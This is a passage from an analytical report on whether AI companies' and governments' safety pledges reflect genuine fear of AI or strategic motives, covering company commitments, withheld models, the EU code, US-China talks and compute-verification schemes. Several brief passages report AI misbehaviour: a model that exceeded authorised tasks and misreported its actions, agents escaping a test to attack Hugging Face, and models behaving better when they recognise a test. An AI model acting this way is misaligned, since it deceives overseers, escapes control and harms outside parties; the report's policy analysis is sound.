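| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.98) | No |

The signers average about 1.7 and the non-signers 1.0, but the difference comes almost entirely from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which all had safety frameworks before or around the time of the Seoul summit. The other three signers scored barely higher than the two companies that didn't sign. The difference therefore looks much more like selection than an effect of the pledge, though the evidence is weak because there are only two non-signers, both Chinese. No company got better than a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophic loss of control. This counts against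 the view that the leading companies signed out of fear of their own AI, since such a fear should show most clearly in those plans.

Companies' results depend heavily on what a scorecard measures. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which shares some researchers and methods with the White House study, scores companies on how much they disclose about their training data, computing power and the use of their models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the 2025 edition used new indicators and covered some new companies. IBM came first with 95 points and xAI tied for last with 14. Yet METR's list of companies that had published a safety framework included xAI but not IBM.

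## AI companies' stated reasons and their later decisions

Scorecards combine many promises, so they rarely show what a company did when keeping a particular promise went against its interests. Some promises are documented well enough to follow individually, from the company's reasons for making them, which are nearly all stated motives, to the point when keeping them would have put the company at a disadvantage.

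### The pause letter and xAI

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, for at least six months. Elon Musk was one of the best-known signatories. The stated reason was that laboratories were racing to build systems that not even their creators could reliably control, and that a pause would give everyone time to agree on safety rules.

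Musk had registered a company called X.AI in Nevada on 9 March, about two weeks before the date on the letter. In April, newspapers reported that he was recruiting researchers and had bought thousands of the processors used to train AI. When he launched xAI in July, he said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that this wasn't realistic, so he would try to build it well. xAI released its first model, Grok, that November.

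None of this broke the terms of the letter. The signatories had proposed that everyone pause, and had not promised to pause alone. The first Grok was also weaker than GPT-4, and it came out after the six months would have ended.

Critics concluded that Musk wanted OpenAI to pause development while he caught up. The registration is fair evidence for this, since it came before the letter. But someone who expected the pause to fail might prepare a company and recommend the pause anyway, as a party would in the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe. Musk has since said he knew the letter was futile and only wanted to be on record as recommending a pause. He said this after he had started competing, so it is weak evidence of why he signed.

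Musk gave up almost nothing by signing, so his signature reveals little either way. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that he responded favourably in September 2026 when Amodei called for slower AI development. His next decisions may be a better test, because this time he runs a company that would have to slow down.

### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It said such systems might arrive within the decade and could lead to human extinction. It promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had "secured to date", to be used over four years.

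Keeping this promise soon conflicted with OpenAI's commercial work, because any processor the team used couldn't serve customers or train the next product. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that OpenAI had come to prioritise products over safety. OpenAI disbanded the team within days. *Fortune* then reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for processors and had never come close to providing the promised 20 per cent.

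Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied to Leike that the company had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it. That August, after senators asked about the pledge, Altman described it as a commitment of at least 20 per cent of computing resources to safety work across the whole company. This promise is looser because it could cover product testing that OpenAI would have done anyway.

The original pledge was also smaller than it sounded. Suppose a company has secured 100 million processor-hours when it makes such a promise. It must then give its safety team 20 million, or 5 million a year for four years. If the company uses a billion hours in the fourth year, the team's share that year is 0.5 per cent.

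OpenAI published no figures that would settle how many processors the team received. Former employees' accounts are usable evidence here because they concern what the company did, not why it made the pledge, though some of them had a grievance. The team's leaders were probably sincere about the fears they stated. If the accounts are right, the pledge failed because other people decided who got the processors and nobody outside the company could check.

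### Safety policies that depend on rivals

A company's safety policy is a promise about its own conduct, and competitors usually give nothing in return, so S in the earlier formula is zero. If the chance of detection is 50 per cent and the other numbers are those in the first table, even the developer that fears its own larger model would expect to lose only 1 unit from a breach and to gain 2. If careless rivals were training such models anyway, its breach would add little danger, and it would gain close to 10.

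Anthropic made a similar argument when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) split this commitment into plans that Anthropic expects to carry out whatever others do, and stricter recommendations for the whole industry that it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the most careless would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened, so it loosened its promise because it expected that rivals would not match it.

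In *responsible scaling policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, speaking for himself and not for Anthropic, points out that the company could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions said it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. He accepts that readers could easily have taken the policy as a binding promise. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* concludes that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow, but warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

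Anthropic's current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), keeps a firm promise to delay in two situations. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until it matches them. Anthropic makes no firm promise if a careless competitor is close behind, though it says it would strongly consider pausing.

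OpenAI had already added a condition about rivals to its own policy, the Preparedness Framework. In the first version, published in December 2023, OpenAI promised to release only models whose risk it rated as medium or lower after safeguards. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the danger has changed and publicly announce the adjustment, and it must still keep stronger safeguards than the other developer.

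OpenAI's requirements stay in force until it finds that a rival has behaved badly, whereas Anthropic's firm promises apply only once it has good evidence that its rivals are careful or far behind. Since companies know little about one another's precautions, Anthropic's promises will probably apply less often than OpenAI's requirements. A company that fears AI and doesn't want to be the only one to stop would probably set conditions like these, but they would be equally useful to a company that wants a respectable excuse to drop its commitments.

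Some revisions were unrelated to competition with rivals. In May 2025 Anthropic made its next security standard easier to meet by no longer requiring protection against sophisticated insiders. It said the main danger at that level came from large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards, not from the few employees able to steal the model. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4 under the new standard, although it was not yet certain that the model needed it.

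Anthropic has also met some targets it set for itself. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October 2026 the company finished an automated system for finding holes in its biological weapons safeguards, almost three months ahead of schedule. These targets are public goals rather than firm commitments, and Anthropic itself judged whether it had met this one.

### Holding back finished models

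The most expensive promise for an AI company to keep may be one that stops it from selling a model it has already built. In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch the following month, explaining that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The model did worse than its predecessor in evaluations of whether it stayed within its authorised tasks and whether it accurately reported what it had done, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

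In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026), Jasper Jackson gives OpenAI a fair amount of credit for scrapping the model. The decision seems to have been the company's own, and it had recently paused development of other models for similar reasons. But he objects to a private company deciding whether the public gets a potentially dangerous product.

The decision was less of a sacrifice for OpenAI than it might have been. The company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two other models the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*), and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Customers also have little use for an assistant that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to cancel the model as well as a safety reason.

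OpenAI was also under suspicion at the time because its agents had escaped from a test that summer and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Another embarrassing failure could have brought lawsuits or stricter rules. The decision is good evidence that OpenAI will give up some revenue when a model fails its tests, but the company would have made the same decision whether it feared its own AI or damage to its reputation.

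In November, Anthropic told investors in an amended filing for its stock market launch that it might soon reach what its safety policy calls dramatic AI-driven acceleration. The policy defines this as the point when AI speeds up AI research so much that the pace of progress roughly doubles. IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) reports that the company also admitted it had not noticed an earlier jump in its research speed while it was happening. Anthropic said it was considering a change to its policy to keep humans in charge of developing its most advanced models. The filing is somewhat better evidence than a blog post because companies can be sued for misleading investors, though sceptics could still read it as advertising.

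Anthropic had changed the definition of this threshold in July so that steady or slowing overall progress would not meet it, even if AI was making that progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been. Anthropic still expected to reach the threshold, though a critic could call the change moving the goalposts.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could catch up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The pause doesn't cover development, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) Amodei calls a pause in development both infeasible and undesirable. Delaying new products just before selling shares to the public looks like a real sacrifice, but a company that keeps its newest models for its own research might even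 extend its lead while its customers wait. How long the pause lasts, and whether it continues after a competitor releases a strong model, will be better evidence of Anthropic's motives than the announcement.

### The EU code of practice

The promises described so far had little legal backing. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, but the AI Act imposes the underlying duties on companies whether they sign or not. Independent experts wrote the code for the European Commission, which published it in July 2025. One chapter covers technical documentation and another covers copyright, including respect for website owners who don't want their content used for training. The third, on safety and security, applies only to developers of the most powerful models, who must assess and limit severe risks, protect model weights and report serious incidents.

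A company that doesn't sign must find its own way to show that it obeys the law, and the Commission has warned such companies to expect more requests for information. The maximum fine for breaking the law is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Meta, whose 2024 revenue was about $165 billion, that would be about $5 billion. The duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine companies followed a year later.

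OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and the French developer Mistral were among the first to sign the whole code. Anthropic said the code reflected its own principles of transparency and safety, while OpenAI presented its signature as part of its plans to expand in Europe. Google signed despite complaining that the code and the law could slow European AI, depart from EU copyright law and expose trade secrets.

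Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Google made similar complaints but signed, so the complaints don't explain why the two companies decided differently. None of the large Chinese developers was on the first list of signatories.

xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It said that it supported AI safety but that the copyright chapter was a clear overreach and other parts would harm innovation. This fits Musk's long-standing public concern about dangerous AI, but it would also suit a company that trains on large amounts of other people's writing. In July 2025 xAI had released Grok 4 without a safety report, and it published one in August, a few weeks after it agreed to sign. The code may have had some effect on xAI, although researchers at rival companies had also criticised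 the missing report in public.

The law weakens the link between a company's motives and its conduct. In the earlier model, it adds a possible fine to the consequences of a detected breach, whether or not the company signed. A company may therefore sign mainly because it will have to do most of the work anyway, a motive close to an inducement. Refusing is more informative than signing, because it means giving up the simplest way to prove compliance. But Meta's refusal shows only that it disliked this method of proof or wanted to contest the rules, not that it planned to break the law.

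Signing can also help a company avoid other rules. In August 2025, OpenAI urged California's governor to treat companies as complying with the state's requirements if they had signed the EU code or an agreement with a federal testing body.

### The charge that safety rules protect the leaders

Leading companies have often asked governments to regulate AI, and critics suspect them of trying to burden competitors. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering. In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (2026), Rod Trent wrote that slowing the frontier "sounds like statesmanship and functions like a moat". Karpf grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei asked everyone to slow down.

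The charge is plausible, since a rule based on one company's practices can cost its rivals more to follow, and a general slowdown would tend to preserve the companies' existing ranking. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argues that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage" or the American lead.

The rules AI companies support often don't fit the charge that they want regulation to keep start-ups out. California's frontier AI law, which Anthropic endorsed in 2025, places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue of more than $500 million. In its safety policy, Anthropic also asks regulators to spare smaller developers unnecessary burdens. Anthropic may still want to hold back its large competitors, but a company that wanted to keep start-ups out would presumably not support lighter rules for them.

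OpenAI's early lobbying is also hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the charge. In May 2023 Altman told the US Senate that the government should license the most powerful models, and many critics took this as an attempt to shut out newcomers. The following month *Time* published a document that OpenAI had sent to EU officials in 2022, arguing that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. Because OpenAI hadn't written the document for the public, it is better evidence of the company's private motives than a speech. It suggests that OpenAI wanted lighter rules for its own products rather than heavier ones for everybody. Altman could still have hoped that licences in the United States would hold back his competitors there.

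### Anthropic's draft bill

A bill that Anthropic drafted for Congress in 2026 is more useful evidence, because the company shared it with only a few congressional offices before *Politico* published it on 16 October. The bill would require outside evaluators to examine the developers of frontier models and their systems. According to Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026), the evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but could certify themselves, and the department could never set standards for them. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. Evaluators who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to report it, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

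Under the draft, the Commerce Department could block a model only if it convinced a federal court that the model posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The court would owe no deference to the department or the evaluator. The draft required the court to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public, but didn't require it to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

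Anthropic's draft bill would also override state laws on frontier AI in California, New York and Illinois, though not state child safety laws. The FRONTIER Act, a stronger bill already before Congress, would override much the same laws. But Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

Safety advocates objected strongly. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode argued that the bill would probably make it harder for a court to restrict a dangerous model than it is under existing law. Hashim thinks the draft handles security, loss of control and automated AI research better than the FRONTIER Act does, but that Anthropic's business interests outweighed its concern for safety.

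Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered the critics in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Cimino said that the draft translated the company's published proposals into legal language and didn't include everything it wanted. The draft took its risk threshold from California law, and he agreed that the threshold was probably due for review. He argued that a power to halt models needed safeguards against abuse, but that the bar shouldn't be so high that nobody could use the power when it was needed. He promised to revise the section on state law to give states a clearer role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut down a model. He also said that some members of Congress would be reluctant to pass a bill that didn't limit regulation.

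By late November, Amodei was arguing that federal law should mainly set minimum standards that states could add to, and that it shouldn't weaken companies' liability for harm (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). On state law, this is a clear change from the draft, but it came after the backlash, so it can't show what Anthropic wanted in September or October.

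The draft is weak evidence that Anthropic wanted to burden its rivals. A company that wanted to raise its competitors' costs would ask for expensive audits and strict licences, but Anthropic had proposed cheap audits by evaluators without licences. Overriding state laws would also have relieved its competitors as much as Anthropic. Hashim argues that Anthropic was protecting itself after the government had singled it out. Mowshowitz points out that the government had already, in practice, blocked Anthropic's model Fable 5. The bill therefore looks more like an attempt to limit what the government could do to Anthropic. The electric utilities that joined the Climate Challenge early seem to have had a similar motive, hoping to avoid mandatory rules. A company with this motive could still sincerely fear its own models, but the fear would be less likely to lead it to accept strong outside control.

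### Telling a safety motive from a rival-constraint motive

A sincere company may also profit from safety rules, so it is more useful to look for situations where a company that wants safety would act differently from one that wants to constrain its rivals.

| What to look for | If the company wants to constrain rivals | If the company wants safety | Anthropic's record so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms that would cost it more than its rivals | Opposes them or adds exceptions | Accepts them | Mixed: it supports limits on AI that improves itself, but its draft bill made models hard to block |
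| Conduct while rivals are not bound | Does only what pays | Makes some sacrifices alone | Mixed: it dropped its unconditional promise, but later paused general releases |
| Rivals meeting the standard cheaply | Loses interest or asks for a costlier rule | Welcomes it | No clear case |
| Inspection of its own work | Wants rivals inspected first | Accepts inspection before rivals do | It invited outside evaluators in before any law required it |

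The last row of the table is the strongest evidence for Anthropic's sincerity. In September 2026 Amodei promised, without waiting for competitors, to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees, and the evaluators had started work by November. This risks embarrassing Anthropic and may reveal some of its secrets. But Amodei wants governments to require the same of other companies, and Anthropic would find such a rule easier to meet because it has already made the arrangements. He also describes competition over safety as a way to attract staff and customers, so Anthropic could have done the same to improve its reputation.

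A proposed limit on how fast AI may improve itself would be a harder test, because it would bind the company with the best models first. To pass, Anthropic would have to support a version that applied before its competitors caught up, and keep supporting it if they began to overtake. Internal documents could settle the matter sooner. If a company estimated what a rule would cost each competitor before deciding to back it, that would be strong evidence that it wanted to constrain rivals, especially if its support then depended on the estimate rather than the danger. Such documents may well become public through litigation, as some of the OpenAI founders' early emails did when Musk sued the company.

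## AI agreements between governments and the verification they allow

Governments' motives are even harder to document than companies', because lawsuits rarely make diplomatic papers public and most governments keep them secret for decades. The United States and China held two summits in the autumn of 2026, and even establishing what they agreed about AI takes some work.

### What the United States and China agreed

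The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) says concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September. In *AI Safety*, Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026) expected little agreement, and they were mostly right.

The written record of the agreement is short. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit announced a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the wording, which uses "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" because Trump thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. CBS News reports that both governments confirmed the channel. But Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence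 dialogue and incident channel* that the White House didn't define an incident. Berkowitz (2026) adds in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it isn't clear what each side would tell the other. If a Chinese company's AI agents broke into an American hospital's network, the US government could call the Chinese government about it, but no published term requires the Chinese government to call first.

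Yonhap took the November date to refer to the leaders' next meeting, on 19 November in Shenzhen. If so, the two governments could keep that promise just by talking. Xinhua's official account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi urged both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. It attributes this to Xi alone and includes no reply from Trump. The declaration that the two men issued with Vladimir Putin that day covered nuclear war, fuel supplies, United Nations reform and officials' immunity from international courts, but not AI (Croucher, *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, 2026).

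The other claims about Shenzhen rest on statements by American officials. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports Trump saying that he and Xi had agreed guardrails for AI were good. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that he also warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation. By "guardrails" he may not have meant new rules, since he had written in September that "our guardrail is the DOJ", the US Department of Justice.

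The understanding on military AI comes from Bessent's television interview the next day. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions" (Reuters). A drone that chose and attacked a single truck by itself would break the first version but perhaps not the second. The undefined word "heavy" left a similar gap in SALT I. Neither government has explained how the pledge would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Outsiders would also struggle to check it, because a drone looks the same whether or not a person approved its target. By contrast, when President Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, the White House put it in writing.

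Even the written accounts need some caution, because each side attributed something close to its own position to the other. According to China's readout of the September talks, Trump said that AI "concerns the future of humanity" and that the two countries should cooperate more on it. Hours before the talks, Trump had posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) quotes both the readout and the post.

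### What each side may have wanted

China says it wants to prevent misuse of AI and keep it under human control. American officials are more divided. Trump argues for unfettered development to keep the country's edge, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, supports dialogue with China but says it must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan). Nobody has published an internal record of these talks from either government, so everything that follows about their private motives is inference.

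A wish to constrain its rival, China, doesn't explain why the United States agreed to an incident channel, but it is better at explaining why Washington has gone no further. American policy does show signs of this motive. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres (Reuters). Berkowitz notes that Trump has also said that beating China is what mainly matters in AI. But an incident channel slows neither country, and chip controls already hold China back without its consent. Washington has a reason to avoid a broader agreement, since a general limit on frontier training would stop American companies first.

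China's talk of safety can similarly be read as an attempt to catch up. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in September. Xi also told Trump that the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", which would suit the country that is behind. But a trailing state that wanted to use an agreement to catch up should ask for a cap on frontier training, and neither Xinhua's account of Shenzhen nor the September remarks that Stan quotes include such a request. Bessent also said that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it can buy under licence, because it is trying to build its own (Reuters). That makes a simple trade of safety promises for H200s less likely, though China may still want better chips.

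China may also be trying to win over other countries. In July it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, and offered it to developing countries as a way to share AI. Pakistan, a founding member, told the UN Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology", which Roytburg reads as a criticism of American chip controls. Roytburg thinks Xi's talk of human control lets Beijing present itself as the responsible party. If enough countries came to see chip controls as unfair, China would gain an advantage as well as a good reputation. But Xi's phrase closely matched what AI scientists and diplomats had told the Security Council the day before, and a sincerely worried government could have borrowed it too. Thorbecke (2026) argues in *The AI arms race has a new front* that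 China's AI industry is finding it harder to treat safety as a minor issue.

The incident channel is the best evidence that the United States was seeking stability. In talks with the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng before the September summit, Bessent proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Trump had been calling fears about AI a hoax that same month, so the proposal is hard to explain as publicity. Publicity is a more plausible motive for the November understandings. Trump's party had just lost control of Congress, analysts told Reuters that he wanted to bolster his standing, and Bessent presented the military pledge as one of the trip's major achievements.

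### The Paris Call and the value of a cheap signature

On 9 November 2026 a group of governments and companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

Signatories of the Paris Call promised to support outside testing of models where appropriate and to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines and no common limit on risk. A company could therefore sign, decide that outside testing wasn't appropriate for its next model, and release it without breaking its word. Unlike the Paris Call, the Seoul commitments had a deadline, which made it possible to see which signatories were late.

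Signing an agreement that demands so little is weak evidence of motive. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a company is sincere about safety. Suppose also that 90 per cent of sincere companies would sign such a text, and 80 per cent of insincere ones. If the company signs, the observer should raise the estimate to only 53 per cent. If it refuses, the observer should lower it to 33 per cent. Refusal changes the estimate more because most companies of either kind would sign.

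However, that inference holds only if insincerity is the most likely reason for refusing, and it may not be for the absentees. The US government objects to international rules on AI in general and has asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern the technology (Stan). China has its own organisation to promote. Google had already signed the stricter Seoul commitments and the EU code of practice, so the burden of complying with the Paris text is unlikely to explain its absence.

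### How governments could check one another

In September, Amodei proposed to the Security Council that governments start with small agreements everyone could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build ways to verify one another's commitments, and only after that a global alert system (Roytburg). The United States and China have started with the last step, alerts, without any verification. An incident channel can work without inspectors, but a limit on training would need them, at least between governments that distrust each other.

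Inspectors would first have to find the computers. Analysts can search satellite images for large cooling systems, new substations and waste heat, then compare what they find with electricity use and chip sales. If manufacturers have sold a country 200,000 advanced chips and its declared data centres hold 170,000, inspectors would have another 30,000 to find. Satellites may miss sites with fewer than about 10,000 H100 chips. Each H100 performs around 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, so a hidden site of that size could do about 3.5 × 10²³ a day. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, which this site could complete in two months. A run 50 times larger would take it eight years. Satellite monitoring may therefore be enough to police a cap on training compute near today's frontier, but not one set at the level of 2023. Several hidden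 sites working together could finish a large run sooner, which would make even the higher cap harder to police.

Governments can't refuse satellite searches, which reveal little that a rival couldn't learn anyway. Chip records are more sensitive. China's could show which American chips it had obtained despite export controls, and America's could show where its intelligence agencies do their computing. Either government might therefore refuse to open its records, even if it badly wanted a cap.

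Checking that a known cluster isn't running a forbidden training run is harder, because the same chips can train a model or answer customers' questions. Chips that train a single model together normally exchange huge amounts of data, while those that serve customers can mostly work in small groups. Inspectors could therefore meter or limit the data passing between groups. This would expose fairly little, perhaps how busy the site is and how its operator has arranged it. But engineers keep finding ways to train with less communication, and in a growing part of training, the model generates answers and learns from the best ones, which looks a lot like serving customers.

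The other method is to check the work itself. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally store a fingerprint of the model weights they are working on. The operator keeps a record of how it trained each model. Inspectors choose chips at random, read the fingerprints, and ask the operator to show which declared training run produced them. They confirm the answer by repeating a short piece of that run and checking whether the fingerprint matches.

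This can catch a large violation with few samples. If 2,000 of a site's 10,000 chips have worked on a secret run, checking ten random chips gives an 89 per cent chance of picking at least one of them. If only 100 have, inspectors would need to check about 230 for a 90 per cent chance. The scheme depends on chips whose owner can't falsify the fingerprints, and a government with the chips in its own building has plenty of time to try. Repeating part of a run also requires the training data and code, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. In principle, a sealed computer could do the comparison and reveal only whether the fingerprints matched. Getting two hostile intelligence services to trust that computer may be the hardest part.

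A developer that promises to test its models could test a cautious version of a model and release another. To guard against this, the developer would give inspectors a cryptographic fingerprint of the model before the test, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one of the model's weights. Secure hardware would then confirm that the tested model had that fingerprint and that the evaluator's test ran. Inspectors would later check that the model on the developer's servers still matched the fingerprint, and the weights would stay under the developer's control throughout.

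This detects a swapped model or an invented result. It can't detect a weak test, a model that behaves better when it recognises a test, or a second model that the developer never declared. Developers would also have to register every new version of a model, because each update breaks the match, and updates are frequent. Some of the secrets at risk belong to the evaluator. A government's questions about biological weapons could reveal what it knows and fears, and the questions might be dangerous in their own right.

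On-site inspection can support all of these checks. Inspectors can count chips, compare serial numbers, examine cabling, seal equipment and interview staff. They can also find things that remote methods miss, such as a second hall of undeclared machines. But inspection exposes more of the site than other methods do, including its layout, security and newest hardware, so the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe is most severe for on-site inspection. OPCW inspectors face the same problem in chemical plants.

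The table shows how each motive would probably affect a party's response. A party that signs because of an inducement will tend to accept whatever the other side wants in return.

| Check | Stability motive | Rival-constraint motive | Reputation motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip records | Accepts, unless they expose military sites or illicit purchases | Accepts if the rival has more to hide | Accepts if the totals can stay confidential |
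| Cable meters and repeated training runs | Accepts if the system protects its methods | Accepts if it expects to learn more than it reveals | Refuses, since few outsiders would notice |
| Confirmed evaluations | Accepts | Accepts if the rival's models are likelier to fail | Prefers to publish its own results |
| On-site inspection | Accepts limited visits and wants the same abroad | Demands visits where the rival is strongest and resists them at home | Accepts announced visits |

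An eager offer of inspections is ambiguous evidence of a state's motives. A trailing state with few secrets might propose very open inspections because its engineers would learn a great deal from the leader's data centres. The same offer from the leader would be better evidence that it wants stability, since the leader has more to lose.

### A training limit when the balance shifts

A hypothetical example shows how treaty clauses could help keep two states with different motives in an agreement. The leading state's largest model took 100 units of computing to train, and its new data centres could train one that takes 800. The trailing state has trained a model that took 25 units and could train one that takes 200. They agree not to train any model that takes more than 100 units. The leading state signs because it fears larger models, including its own. The trailing state does not fear them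 and signs to slow the leader down.

The leader's capacity then doubles every year, while the trailing state's doubles every six months. After two years, each could train a model of 3,200. Six months later, the trailing state is ahead, and the cap restricts it more than it restricts the leader.

The earlier formula, G ≤ p(S + R), shows how this affects the trailing state. Its gain from a secret breach (G) stays at 10 and the damage to its reputation (R) at 2, but it values the leader's restraint (S) less and less. The last column adds a benefit worth 6 that a party loses if others catch it breaking the cap. In this simplified example, each side believes the other is complying.

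| Time | Leader could train | Trailing state could train | S for the trailing state | Detection needed | Detection needed with the added benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing | 800 | 200 | 25 | 37% | 30% |
| Month 24 | 3,200 | 3,200 | 10 | 83% | 56% |
| Month 30 | About 4,500 | 6,400 | 5 | No rate is enough | 77% |

The leader's position changes in the opposite direction. At first it cares little about the trailing state's restraint, so its S is only 5. Because it fears its own larger models, its G is 2, and a detection rate of 29 per cent is enough to keep it compliant. Without that fear its G would be 10, no detection rate would be enough, and it would probably refuse to sign. In this example, the leader's signature is much better evidence of a stability motive than the trailing state's.

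The added benefit could come from an *equal access* clause. As long as they stayed in the agreement, both states would share safety research and could use the same jointly monitored data centres for medicine, science and business. The leader would be wise to offer computing time in those data centres rather than chips to take home, because the chips could speed up the trailing state's own build-up. At month 30, neither access nor better inspection is enough alone. The trailing state would gain 10 by breaking the agreement, while its expected loss is 6.5 with access and 50 per cent detection, or 5.6 with 80 per cent detection and no access. With access and 80 per cent detection, the expected loss is 10.4, and the trailing state complies.

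The prospect of losing access can keep a state from openly leaving an agreement, which inspection can't do. At month 30, a trailing state that leaves gains 10 but loses the leader's restraint, worth 5. If it also lost access worth 6, its losses would total 11, so it would narrowly prefer to stay.

A notice period would make leaving even less attractive if the departing state had to respect the cap until its notice expired, while the other could resume training immediately. If a large run takes three months, four months' notice would let the leader finish one before the trailing state could lawfully begin, so the trailing state could not gain a head start by surprise. The notice would also protect the trailing state in the early months, when the leader could otherwise extend its lead.

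The first review date should fall before the balance shifts, perhaps at month 18. The leader could then train a model of about 2,300 and the trailing state one of 1,600, so both could still gain from a bargain. By month 30 the trailing state would have a clear reason to demand a looser cap, and the leader would have a clear reason to refuse. A state that signed to constrain its rival may prefer a fixed expiry date, but each side would then spend the last months preparing to race. It would be safer for the old terms to continue if the review failed, with the exit clause still available.

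*Staged inspection* suits these numbers because the trailing state needs closer monitoring over time. The two states could begin with declarations checked by satellite, add cable meters after a year, and start repeating pieces of training runs before month 24. Each would see whether the other's early declarations were honest before exposing more valuable secrets. The risk is that the trailing state must accept more inspection just as it is losing interest in the deal, so the two sides should fix the schedule when they sign and release each part of the shared access only after the matching stage of inspection begins.

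### Where the comparison with arms control fails

Arms control is a better guide to verifying limits on chips than on models, because advanced chips, like missile launchers, are physical objects that inspectors can count. Only a few companies can make the best chips, so governments can start counting with those companies' sales. But that advantage may shrink as China builds its own supply chain, because American sales records will then cover a smaller share of China's chips.

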